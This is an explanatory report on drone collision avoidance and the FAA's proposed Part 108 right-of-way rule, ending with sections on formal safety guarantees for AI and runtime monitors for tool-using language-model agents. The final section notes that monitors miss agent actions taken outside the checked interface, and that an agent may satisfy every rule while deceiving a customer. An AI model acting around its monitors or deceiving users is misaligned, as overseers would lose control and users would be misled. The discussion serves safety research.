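The camera's range was slightly too short for the small drone, and long enough for the Cirrus only in better conditions. Dolph and colleagues still considered the approach feasible and expected dedicated hardware to process the images at least ten times faster. Their software used conventional image processing, but the calculation also applies to neural networks.

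The detection range a drone needs depends heavily on the definition of well clear. F3442 requires 2,000 feet of separation, a distance this drone would take about 61 seconds to fly. It would have to begin its turn when the Cirrus was about 3,800 metres away, too far away for anyone to find it in the images. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could wait until the Cirrus was about 2,200 metres away, so a regulator cannot set one detection range for every drone.

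Filtering out false alarms also affects the range. To avoid reacting to clouds or birds, the software reported an aircraft only after detecting it in at least 30 frames. At five frames per second, this accounts for the 6 seconds of detection time, during which the Cirrus comes 378 metres closer. Requiring fewer frames would give the drone more time but produce more false tracks.

### The ViSafe tests

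ViSafe uses a learned detector called AirTrack, which compares pairs of images, marks likely aircraft and estimates their distance. A separate network rejects objects that do not look like aircraft. The avoidance software then makes the smallest change to the drone's planned speed and heading that should keep it a safe distance from other aircraft. The package has six cameras and weighs about 1.6 kilograms.

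According to *Demonstrating ViSafe*, AirTrack can track an aircraft with 95% probability once it spans about 14 pixels. With ViSafe's cameras, that happens at a distance of about 163 times the aircraft's diagonal as seen from the front. This distance was 287 metres for one of the test drones and 525 metres for another, which left 13 or 14 seconds before a head-on collision. The same formula gives about 8,200 feet for a crop duster with a 50-foot wingspan, roughly what the delivery drone over the farm needs. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula is based on a helicopter, and a crop duster's thin wings fill far fewer pixels than one would expect from its wingspan.

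The team ran 12,000 simulated encounters, feeding artificial images to the real onboard computer in ten kinds of weather and light. It also flew 17 real encounters between drones. Without avoidance, every encounter would have brought the aircraft too close together. With ViSafe, these still did:

| Encounter | Simulated | Flown |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 2,213 of 4,000 | 2 of 4 |
| Overtaking | 1,759 of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |
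| Crossing | 2,099 of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |
| All of the above, intruder above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 | 0 of 6 |
| All of the above, intruder below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 | 4 of 6 |

In five more head-on flights, two of them at a closing speed of 144 kilometres per hour, the drones stayed far enough apart. The flights are too few to establish a failure rate, because even six successes in six flights would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The tests also used small drones and much shorter separation distances than F3442 specifies, so the results cannot show whether ViSafe would meet the standard's risk ratios for crewed aircraft.

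The difference between encounters above and below the horizon is much clearer. ViSafe failed in 10% of the simulated encounters above the horizon and 91% of those below it. An aircraft above the horizon stands out against the sky, but one below it appears against fields and trees that shift as the drone moves. The crop duster, at 250 feet, would be below the horizon for a drone hovering at 300 feet.

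The ViSafe paper attributes this weakness partly to shortcuts that the network learned from its training images. The avoidance software has a mathematical guarantee of safe separation, but the paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the cameras never miss an aircraft.

The ViSafe team gives no false-alarm rate, though it says false detections can disrupt the avoidance software. Every test included an intruder on a conflicting course, so the results cannot show how often ViSafe would swerve with no other aircraft nearby. Long recordings of ordinary flight would be a better test of this. Dolph and colleagues cite an earlier system that made no false detections in 6.6 of 14.1 hours of flight video, but that video came from head-on and tail-chase encounters with crewed aircraft.

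Developers could collect more images of aircraft against the ground and test the detector separately on them. They could also exclude aircraft below the horizon from the operational design domain, but the drone over the farm would then need another sensor to find the crop duster.

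## 2022 to December 2026: who must give way when drones fly beyond sight

Small drones have no sensor that reliably detects an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would avoid much of this problem. In much low-level airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, instead of drones yielding to them. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan reported on 3 December that it had not yet appeared, so its terms may still differ from the proposal's.

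### Waivers and the 2022 committee

Under Part 107, the current rule for small drones, operators need a waiver to fly beyond sight. GAO found that the FAA had accepted every available type of sensor for at least one operator. But most of the 1,000 or more waivers rely on ADS-B In. One company uses both ADS-B In and microphones, and its drones turn away automatically when either detects an aircraft.

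The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this "patchwork" of waivers and exemptions has allowed new uses but limited their growth. In June 2021 the FAA set up an advisory committee, the BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee, to recommend a general rule. Its *Final Report* (2022) proposed giving low-flying drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that do, except close to structures, where drones would have priority over all crewed aircraft.

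The committee argued that pilots' eyesight already gives weak protection. It cited an estimate that pilots detect about 70% of the aircraft in their field of view before the two come too close. A typical cockpit shows about a quarter of the sky, so pilots would detect only about 17.5% of all traffic in time. This calculation assumes that traffic is equally likely in every direction, which does not suit a slow or hovering drone. An aeroplane that hits one usually approaches it head-on, so the drone is in the pilot's field of view.

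The committee also cited a more relevant trial by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, in which pilots spotted small drones in 12 of 40 encounters. They saw 9 of 18 moving drones but only 3 of 22 stationary ones. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the stationary detection rate is wide, from about 3% to 35%.

According to JD Supra, a legal news site, 44 members endorsed the report as written and 20 endorsed it with comments. Ten voted against it, eight returned no ballot and four abstained. The opponents included the main airline pilots' union, the helicopter association HAI, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots. HAI (2022) objected to giving drones priority over "aircraft they are unable to detect". The opponents thought pilots see too poorly to be made responsible for avoiding drones, whereas the committee had used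 the same limitation as a reason to rely on electronic signals.

AOPA (2025) complained that the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone community. Its own dissenting letter, AOPA (2022), names one co-chair from Amazon's drone delivery business and another who was director of emerging markets at Air Methods, an air ambulance company.

The FAA told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defence flights that may switch it off, and that these aircraft might not be able to give way. It still kept the committee's main idea in its proposal.

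### What Part 108 would require

According to the FAA, a drone flying under Part 108 would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft is

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device,
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports,
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- over a Category 5 area, the densest of five population categories.

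An area is in Category 5 if it is within half a mile of a map cell with at least 2,500 people. Part 108 drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, as much as many two-seat aeroplanes, and would usually have to stay below 400 feet.

Under a separate provision, drones in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas would have to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position. An aircraft with only a transponder would count as non-cooperative, because the proposal considers only position broadcasts. The FAA, as quoted by AOPA, explains that low-flying crewed aircraft are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace. Most of them must broadcast there, but a transmitter can fail, and controllers can authorise exceptions.

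The proposal also creates *shielded areas*, including the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. NAAA, the crop dusters' trade association, explains in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that drones in these areas would have priority over all aircraft, even those that broadcast their position. AOPA reads the FAA's explanation the same way but notes that the regulation itself does not state this explicitly.

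### The rule as a logical condition

With a letter for each condition, the rule becomes

drone yields = (B or A or T or P) and not S

In every other case the crewed aircraft yields. The table shows what each side can observe in flight:

| Condition | Drone or its operator | Pilot of the crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| B: the aircraft is broadcasting | Can receive a signal, but silence may only mean that the sky is empty | Knows whether the transmitter is on, but not whether the drone receives it |
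| A: the aircraft is in Class B or C airspace | Can check a chart after locating the aircraft | Can check a chart |
| T: the aircraft is taking off or landing | Can guess from its path after locating it | Knows, except near the start or end of the phase |
| P: the aircraft is over a Category 5 area | Can check population data after locating the aircraft | Has no chart that shows these areas |
| S: the drone is in a shielded area | Can measure the distance to the structure | Would have to see the drone and judge the distance |

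Conditions A, T and P depend on where the aircraft is or what it is doing, so the drone has to detect the aircraft before it can apply them. An ADS-B receiver cannot detect an aircraft that does not broadcast. The separate duty to detect such aircraft covers most cases of A and P, but not T. For example, the drone must yield to an ultralight without a transmitter that is landing at a country airport outside Class B and C airspace, but the proposal doesn't require the drone to carry a sensor that could detect it. General Aviation News (2025) reports that drones must also avoid airports and heliports, which makes this case rarer. According to AOPA, however, the proposal does not specify whether private airfields count, or when a departure ends and an arrival begins.

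A similar gap exists at the edge of controlled airspace, because the right of way depends on the crewed aircraft's position while the duty to detect depends on the drone's. A drone just outside Class C airspace would have to yield to a non-broadcasting aircraft just inside it, but again would not be required to carry a sensor that could detect that aircraft.

Condition B raises a different problem because the rule refers to aircraft that broadcast, but the drone can respond only to signals it receives. If a hill or the aircraft's own structure blocks the signal, the pilot still expects the drone to yield while the drone's operator sees no traffic, so neither gives way.

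The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, gave GAO test results for portable transmitters in 2024. How much the signal weakened depended on where the device was in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could multiply. If each of the three factors halved the signal's power, an eighth would remain. Range varies with the square root of power, so a drone that could normally receive the signal from 3 miles away would receive it from about 1 mile.

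The proposal is also inconsistent about the duty to yield. AOPA points out that the amended § 91.113, which applies to all aircraft, contains all four exceptions to the drone's priority. The proposed § 108.195, which sets out when drones must yield, mentions only aircraft that are broadcasting, taking off or landing. A drone would therefore lose its priority over an aircraft that is not broadcasting in Class C airspace, but § 108.195 would not require it to yield. The ordinary rules for converging aircraft would then give priority to the one on the other's right, which could be the drone.

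A passage in AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* makes the FAA's intention clear, stating that drones must yield to broadcasting aircraft and to "those operating in specific locations". But an engineer who programmed a drone from § 108.195 alone would leave out two of the four conditions.

Over open country, away from airports and shielded areas, the drone yields to every aircraft whose signal it receives and otherwise continues. A manufacturer can test this by feeding recorded signals to the drone's software. The pilot's task is harder to test because it depends on the pilot seeing the drone.

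### The crop duster has to give way

The crop duster over the farm does not broadcast. It is in uncontrolled airspace over thinly populated land, and it is neither taking off nor landing. None of the four exceptions applies, so its pilot would have to yield to the delivery drone. The pilot could work this out before the flight, but knowing it would not help the pilot find the drone.

In the earlier example, the crop duster flies at 200 feet per second along a line that passes 300 feet to one side of the hovering drone. To avoid an NMAC by turning, the pilot has to move the aircraft at least another 200 feet sideways, which takes about 4.6 seconds in a 30-degree bank. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the delay assumed in TCAS, the aircraft covers about 1,900 feet from first sighting to the end of the maneuver. At that distance, a drone five feet wide looks about as wide as a pencil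 nine feet away, and the pilot is also watching the crop and looking out for power lines. The BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee noted that pilots flying low are less able to look for traffic because they have to concentrate on terrain and obstacles.

Part 108 would require drones to fly with their anti-collision lights on, a requirement NAAA had requested for 12 years. Lights should make drones easier to see, but the Embry-Riddle results suggest that many pilots would still miss a small hovering drone.

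The proposed Part 108 would rely on the crewed aircraft's pilot to prevent the collision, whereas F3442 and DO-396 assume that the pilot will not react. A drone built to F3442 could still turn away if its sensor detected the crop duster, but the pilot would now have a legal reason to turn as well, and the two manoeuvres could cancel out.

An operator could also comply with Part 108 here without such a sensor. A drone with only an ADS-B receiver has a risk ratio of 1 against the crop duster, because the receiver makes no difference. F3442's usual limit is 0.30. Pilots would have to see and avoid 70% of the drones they were about to meet to provide the same protection. If they saw half, as they did with moving drones in the Embry-Riddle trial, and avoided all of those, the ratio would be 0.50. If they saw about 14%, the trial's rate for stationary drones, it would be 0.86.

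According to ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules*, DO-365, the standard for larger drones, suggests following the ordinary rules in § 91.113 instead. Under those rules, a crewed aircraft that overtakes a drone must give way, but in other encounters the drone may have to.

If the pilot bought an approved transmitter, the drone would have to yield over the field. But a second drone, inspecting a power line along the field's edge, would have priority over the crop duster only while it is within 50 feet of the line. A pilot approaching the line at 120 knots has no practical way to tell whether the drone is that close. NAAA regards this provision as the most dangerous one for pilots who fly low. The 2022 committee had proposed a wider area, extending 100 feet from structures.

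### Cost, scale and the number of encounters

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided this would cost pilots too much. It proposed instead that pilots could either buy a cheap portable transmitter and keep their right of way, or fly without one and yield to drones.

Drone operators have good reasons to prefer this to a general requirement for better sensors. An ADS-B receiver can detect an aircraft several miles away and gives its speed and direction. Microphones, cameras and radars have shorter ranges or work only in certain conditions, and one operator told GAO that the extra weight would make a drone more dangerous in a collision. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that drone operators also warned that detecting non-broadcasting aircraft is costly and complex, and that such systems have limits on small drones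 in cities. If the FAA required sensors that small drones could not carry, it would in effect ban many flights.

Putting transmitters on crewed aircraft could also cost less than putting sensors on drones, because there are fewer crewed aircraft. The FAA expects 1.18 million commercial drones in the United States by 2029, while AOPA counts just over 200,000 registered general aviation aircraft. If a sensor and a transmitter each cost $1,000, equipping all the drones would cost about $1.2 billion and equipping all the aircraft about $200 million. The difference could be smaller because many of the drones will never fly beyond sight, or larger because many of the aircraft already have ADS-B Out.

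This comparison shows which option is cheaper overall but not who should pay. AOPA argues that drone operators should pay, because they are new to the airspace and want to use it commercially. Aircraft owners have already had to buy expensive equipment, and they pay taxes and fees into the federal aviation trust fund, to which drone operators have not had to contribute. AOPA also wants the government to subsidise portable transmitters, as it subsidised ADS-B Out before requiring it in some airspace in 2020. With a subsidy, the government could choose the cheaper technology without charging pilots for it.

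The case for the FAA's approach also depends on how often drones would meet aircraft that do not broadcast. The 2022 committee said very few general aviation flights took place in the airspace concerned. AOPA calls this the "big sky" theory and lists the pilots who do fly there, including crop dusters, emergency crews, pipeline and power line inspectors, and pilots of seaplanes and ultralights.

Neither side gives the encounter rate that would settle this. Suppose one in 100 encounters between a drone with only a receiver and a non-broadcasting aircraft becomes an NMAC. With one such encounter every 10,000 flight hours, the drone would have one NMAC every million hours, which might justify flying without another sensor. Near a busy farm airstrip, with an encounter every 100 hours, it would have one NMAC every 10,000 hours, which would be hard to accept. A national rule that treats both places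 alike could be right on average but too lax near the airstrip.

### Manoeuvrable drones that pilots cannot see

AOPA's main objection is that right of way has long depended on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. A balloon, which its pilot can hardly steer, has priority over a glider, which has priority over an aeroplane. Many drones can stop in midair or change direction abruptly, so by the same reasoning they should yield to almost everything. A collision could also kill a crop duster's pilot, while the drone has nobody on board.

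AOPA adds that pilots would have to avoid drones they can barely see. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle analysis of aircraft flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. A pilot's chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well below 10% for the kind hobbyists fly. AOPA therefore wants all BVLOS drones to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in every class of airspace. It finds it odd that the FAA would require this ability in Class B and C airspace, where most aircraft must broadcast, but not in other airspace, where many do not.

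The FAA answers that the busiest airspace carries the highest risk, but the two sides are measuring different things. Class B and C airspace may have more low-flying aircraft in total, while other airspace has more that do not broadcast their position. If a drone already has an ADS-B receiver, the value of a second sensor depends mostly on how many nearby aircraft do not broadcast.

AOPA's position is weakest on technology. AOPA says many suitable systems are available or in development, but the onboard sensors in the ViSafe and ASSURE studies often gave too little warning. A drone's agility helps little if it detects the crop duster too late. Ground-based systems did better, so such a requirement would suit deliveries around a fixed base better than inspections along hundreds of miles of pipeline.

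AOPA would accept some exceptions. A drone hovering to inspect a structure might reasonably have priority if other measures made it highly visible.

ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021) suggests letting pilots without ADS-B reserve a block of airspace that drones would stay out of. The crop duster's pilot could reserve the fields for a morning's spraying, and neither side would have to find the other in flight. This would work only if pilots made reservations and kept to them, which is easier for a planned spraying job than for a medical helicopter responding to an accident.

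### Requiring every aircraft to broadcast

Some commenters on the proposal told the FAA that requiring crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions at low altitude was the only workable solution. This would make the right-of-way rule much simpler, because condition B would always be true and drones could yield to all crewed aircraft outside shielded areas. Pilots would no longer need to know which population category they were flying over.

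The benefit would depend on how often drones received the signals. Suppose a drone has a risk ratio of 0.18, F3442's limit, against aircraft whose broadcasts it receives, and a ratio of 1, meaning no protection, against the rest. If it receives a signal in 60% of encounters, its overall risk ratio is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.51. If it receives one in 95% of encounters, the overall ratio falls to about 0.22.

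Some aircraft would remain undetectable under any such rule. A 2018 law bars the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on certain military aircraft, including fighters and bombers. Police aircraft may switch it off on sensitive missions, and transmitters sometimes fail. Some pilots told people GAO interviewed that they were reluctant to broadcast because the FAA or the police could use the data to enforce noise rules.

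AOPA says at least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system to power ADS-B Out. Portable battery-powered devices could solve that problem, but pilots cannot yet buy one that meets the proposed rule. The FAA wrote a standard for an earlier low-cost device, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but told GAO that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of the development cost. Newer portable devices exist as prototypes and would also need approval from the Federal Communications Commission. NAAA objects that the right of way would depend on equipment with no approved standard and no known release date.

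AOPA wants the FAA to require drones to carry receivers. Some companies have suggested sending drones traffic data from the FAA's ground stations instead, but AOPA says the portable devices would transmit directly to other aircraft and not to those stations. A drone that relied on the stations would not detect a pilot who had bought a portable device to keep the right of way.

AOPA supports wide use of these devices but does not think right of way should depend on them. A coalition of crewed aviation groups that signed a joint statement with AOPA asked the FAA to make sure pilots could buy proven devices before drones began to rely on them.

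### The reopened comments

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. The agency held two meetings with drone manufacturers and industry associations on 6 January 2026, then reopened the comment period. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Reopens Part 108 BVLOS Comment Period* (2026) gives the dates as 28 January to 11 February.

The FAA's seven questions show how much of condition B it had left undefined. It asked whether any existing device could meet the proposed rule, and how soon manufacturers could sell one once a standard existed. It also asked whether the performance requirements for ADS-B Out should apply, whether an existing RTCA standard would suffice, and whether devices could keep the user anonymous. It asked, too, about a light or sound to warn the pilot of a fault. Such a warning could alert the pilot to a broken transmitter,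 but probably not to a wing or hill blocking a working one's signal.

In its questions, the FAA did not ask whether right of way should depend on equipment at all, and it said it would disregard comments on subjects outside them. Earlier objections still counted. In its summary of those objections, the FAA criticized the groups that wanted drones to carry more of the burden for not offering solutions to the practical problems that other commenters had raised.

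### GAO's findings and the final review

GAO published its report on 4 February, while the comment period was open. It had interviewed about two dozen organisations, including AOPA, NAAA and the delivery companies Wing and Zipline, so the views it reports are not a representative sample. Its main criticism concerned planning. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically in a system that would begin operating around 2035. The FAA told GAO that this would need new two-way communication technology, because most drones are not allowed to transmit on ADS-B, but it had not set out who would develop it or by when. Its planning timeline for drone detect and avoid ran to 2030 but listed no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had used their limited resources for the BVLOS rule and for waivers.

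GAO recommended that the FAA define roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Department officials told GAO in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft, citing aircraft that do not transmit and satellite signals that can fail or be jammed or faked. But the FAA's proposal would let a drone rely on position broadcasts alone over open country. That is consistent with the officials' warning only if pilots without transmitters can avoid drones themselves, and the Embry-Riddle results suggest that they often cannot.

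The final rule has been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, since 10 July. For now, delivery drones must still yield to crop dusters. The FAA had already missed its deadline for the proposal by almost 11 months. Officials told GAO that the agency will keep deciding on waivers and exemptions case by case until a final rule exists.

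## Whether the method carries over to other learned systems

Katz and colleagues recommend aircraft collision avoidance as a case study for ships, road vehicles and spacecraft, whose designers face many of the same problems in sensing, decision-making and validation. NASA, for example, has begun to assess best practices for avoiding collisions in orbit as satellites and debris multiply. They also think the regulatory history could help with machine learning, because regulators learned to accept a more complex kind of decision-making when they moved from the written rules of TCAS to the computed table of ACAS X. They add that learned systems will need new approval processes that consider the whole system around the learned component.

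All of these examples are vehicles that must avoid collisions. Other researchers want to hold AI systems in general to the standards of aircraft and nuclear plants.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts, each of which has a rough counterpart in collision avoidance:

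| Part | What it must provide | Counterpart in collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world | Encounter models, with models of sensors and pilots |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | The NMAC and well clear volumes, with limits on risk ratios |
| Verifier | A proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Simulated encounters and formal proofs |

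The match is weakest for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Adaptive stress testing, which searches automatically for failures, resembles their level 4. The proofs about ACAS X and its neural networks reach level 9, but only for narrow properties. Simulating random encounters gives a risk ratio with a known sampling error, not a guaranteed bound. Regulators therefore accepted TCAS and ACAS X largely on weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues call for.

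The world models also differ in purpose. Encounter models reproduce typical traffic, whereas the proposed model should cover every relevant effect and, where possible, err on the side of caution. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The proofs that treat an ACAS X encounter as a game work this way.

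Under the proposal, the specification should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Aviation committees provide some of that deliberation, but engineers settled many of the tradeoffs in ACAS X by tuning the system.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if the world model proves wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that a simpler controller could still recover, rather than that an advanced controller is safe indefinitely. The "safeable" advisories of Jeannin and colleagues rest on a similar idea. The design depends on having a recovery manoeuvre, such as an aircraft climbing away, and a software agent has no equivalent for some actions, such as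 sending an email.

### What the critics say is missing

Collision avoidance has advantages that most AI tasks lack. The harm can be defined by the distance between two objects, a few variables can describe an encounter, and radar has recorded millions of flight hours of real traffic.

A general assistant has no such measure of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that someone modelling misinformation would not know who might read an answer or how they would use it. The reply to critics concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and recommends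 starting with fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Software agents are no easier, even though computers follow exact rules. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that engineers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, they would have to specify every way its actions could harm other systems. A collision avoidance specification has a much shorter list of things to protect, though DO-396 still had to rank other aircraft above terrain.

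Dickson objects more broadly that proofs apply to models, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the three-part proposal that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex checked had 300 hidden units each.

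The reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model also has to be correct but not exact. For the crop duster, it would not have to predict the flight path if it included correct limits on how fast the aircraft can fly and turn. This is a good answer where physics sets the limits, but it helps less with how people react to advice.

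Errors in the model also matter more over long tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 96% for an encounter of 40 one-second decisions but only 37% for an agent that takes 1,000 actions. The true probability could be higher.

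A measurable stand-in for harm can also fail once a system optimises for it. An early version of ACAS X, for example, reduced NMACs but reversed its advisories far too often. The engineers caught this because they also measured reversals and examined individual encounters. Such checks are practical for a system with a small set of possible advisories, but much harder for one that can write any text or program.

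### What happened to the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a £59 million programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially directed. The 2024 plan was to show AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One team worked on the pharmaceutical supply chain, which has no equivalent of aviation's radar records. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the supply chain to build its models.

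The programme then changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so training models specifically for the programme was no longer worthwhile. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into modelling and proof tools. It later cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where results come faster. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann added that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

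These reasons do not include a failure of the physical models, so the change does not confirm the critics' argument. But it does mean fewer tests on the kind of system that most resembles an aircraft. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much faster and cheaper to produce, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. Dickson had likewise argued that modelling and specification are harder than proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but notes that world models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

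### A safe distance for automated cars

Road traffic is a closer test of whether the aviation method transfers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They started from the legal duty of care, which, like the duty to stay well clear, has no numerical definition. RSS turns it into five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume that others will give you right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

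For the first rule, the minimum safe gap behind a car travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a while it is responding, and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

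Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres. It falls to 84 metres if we assume the front car brakes no harder than 6 metres per second squared, and rises to 159 metres if we assume the front car might stop instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. Each response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. The limits for several nearby cars are also compatible, so the car can calculate one for each and obey the strictest. ACAS X also assesses intruders separately, but its advice can fail when avoiding one intruder means turning towards another.

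The proof does not determine the right value for b_max. A high value covers more emergencies but makes the car so cautious that it obstructs traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. These values balance safety against usefulness, much as the penalty for an alert does in ACAS X.

RSS also differs from a risk ratio in how it treats fault. It requires only that a car never cause a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent every one. A risk ratio counts every NMAC regardless of who was at fault.

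Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected statistical testing as the main evidence that a car's decisions are safe. To show a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and any software change would restart the count. They did not think simulation could solve this, because other drivers react to what the car does. A simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one version of the software could miss them for a new version that confuses drivers unexpectedly. Drone standards largely avoid this problem by assuming that the other pilot will not react.

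RSS then went to a standards committee. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that the engineering body IEEE began work on "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision-Making". An engineer from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, led the group, and Intel contributed RSS. The standard came out in 2022 under a different title, and *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites it as a standard for "assumptions in safety-related models". The new title suggests that the committee agreed on the assumptions such models should make, like the braking limits above, rather than on a single model.

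Other researchers found gaps in the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses motion in equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody could check whether they were consistent or work out what they implied. The paper restates them in a logic of obligations and permissions to expose ambiguities. The FAA's proposed drone rule has a similar problem, because two of its sections list different conditions for yielding. Researchers have also had to fit the RSS parameters to real traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites one calibration based on recordings of ordinary drivers.

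### Rules for language model agents

A language model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or issues a refund. Researchers have begun to write specifications for the sequence of calls, known as a *trace*. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has conditions that must hold before it runs, and logical formulas define which traces are safe. A shop might require the agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing that customer any refund. *VIGIL* (2026) takes such rules from the documents that describe an agent's skills and turns each decision into a problem for a logic solver, a type of program related to Reluplex. Another system, AgentSpec, uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, much like the if-then rules of TCAS.

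These checks most resemble the comparison of reserved blocks in drone traffic management. Like that comparison, they are exact because they cover only what the agent declares or does through known channels. *Containment Verification* (2026) warns that its guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface. The checks would miss anything an agent did through another route to the internet, just as a traffic system that relies on transmitters would miss an aircraft without one.

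The results so far are mixed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks so that every monitor checked the same behaviour, much as the ACAS X team replayed recorded encounters. The paper found that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on the language of the rules. If the shop's trace shows that an identity check took place but not whose identity was checked, no monitor can apply the refund rule. Replay also cannot show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked it.

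An agent blocked from one action may try something else or abandon the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete tasks safely, and recommends measuring safe completion directly. Drone researchers learned something similar from livelock, in which each avoidance manoeuvre was reasonable but the aircraft never reached its destination. The survey favours monitoring during use over proofs made beforehand, because most agents plan as they go. It also recommends that developers invest in better specifications as well as stronger verification.

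*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks similar to these enforcement systems and found no significant effect. It also reports that developers usually introduce each enforcement system with its own benchmark. The 2011 collision avoidance logic had the same advantage in its first test, but its designers later used a model fitted to radar data. Agent developers would need a comparable record of ordinary use to turn benchmark scores into failure rates.

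Stress testing has carried over more directly. Katz and colleagues cite a 2025 version for language models that searches for unsafe prompts that also resemble probable text, much as the aviation version searches for the most likely path to a collision.

Rules about actions cannot cover some requirements. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness and deception, because judging them requires interpreting the agent's words. The shop's agent could satisfy every rule, checking the customer's identity and issuing the correct refund, and still give the customer a false reason for the delay.
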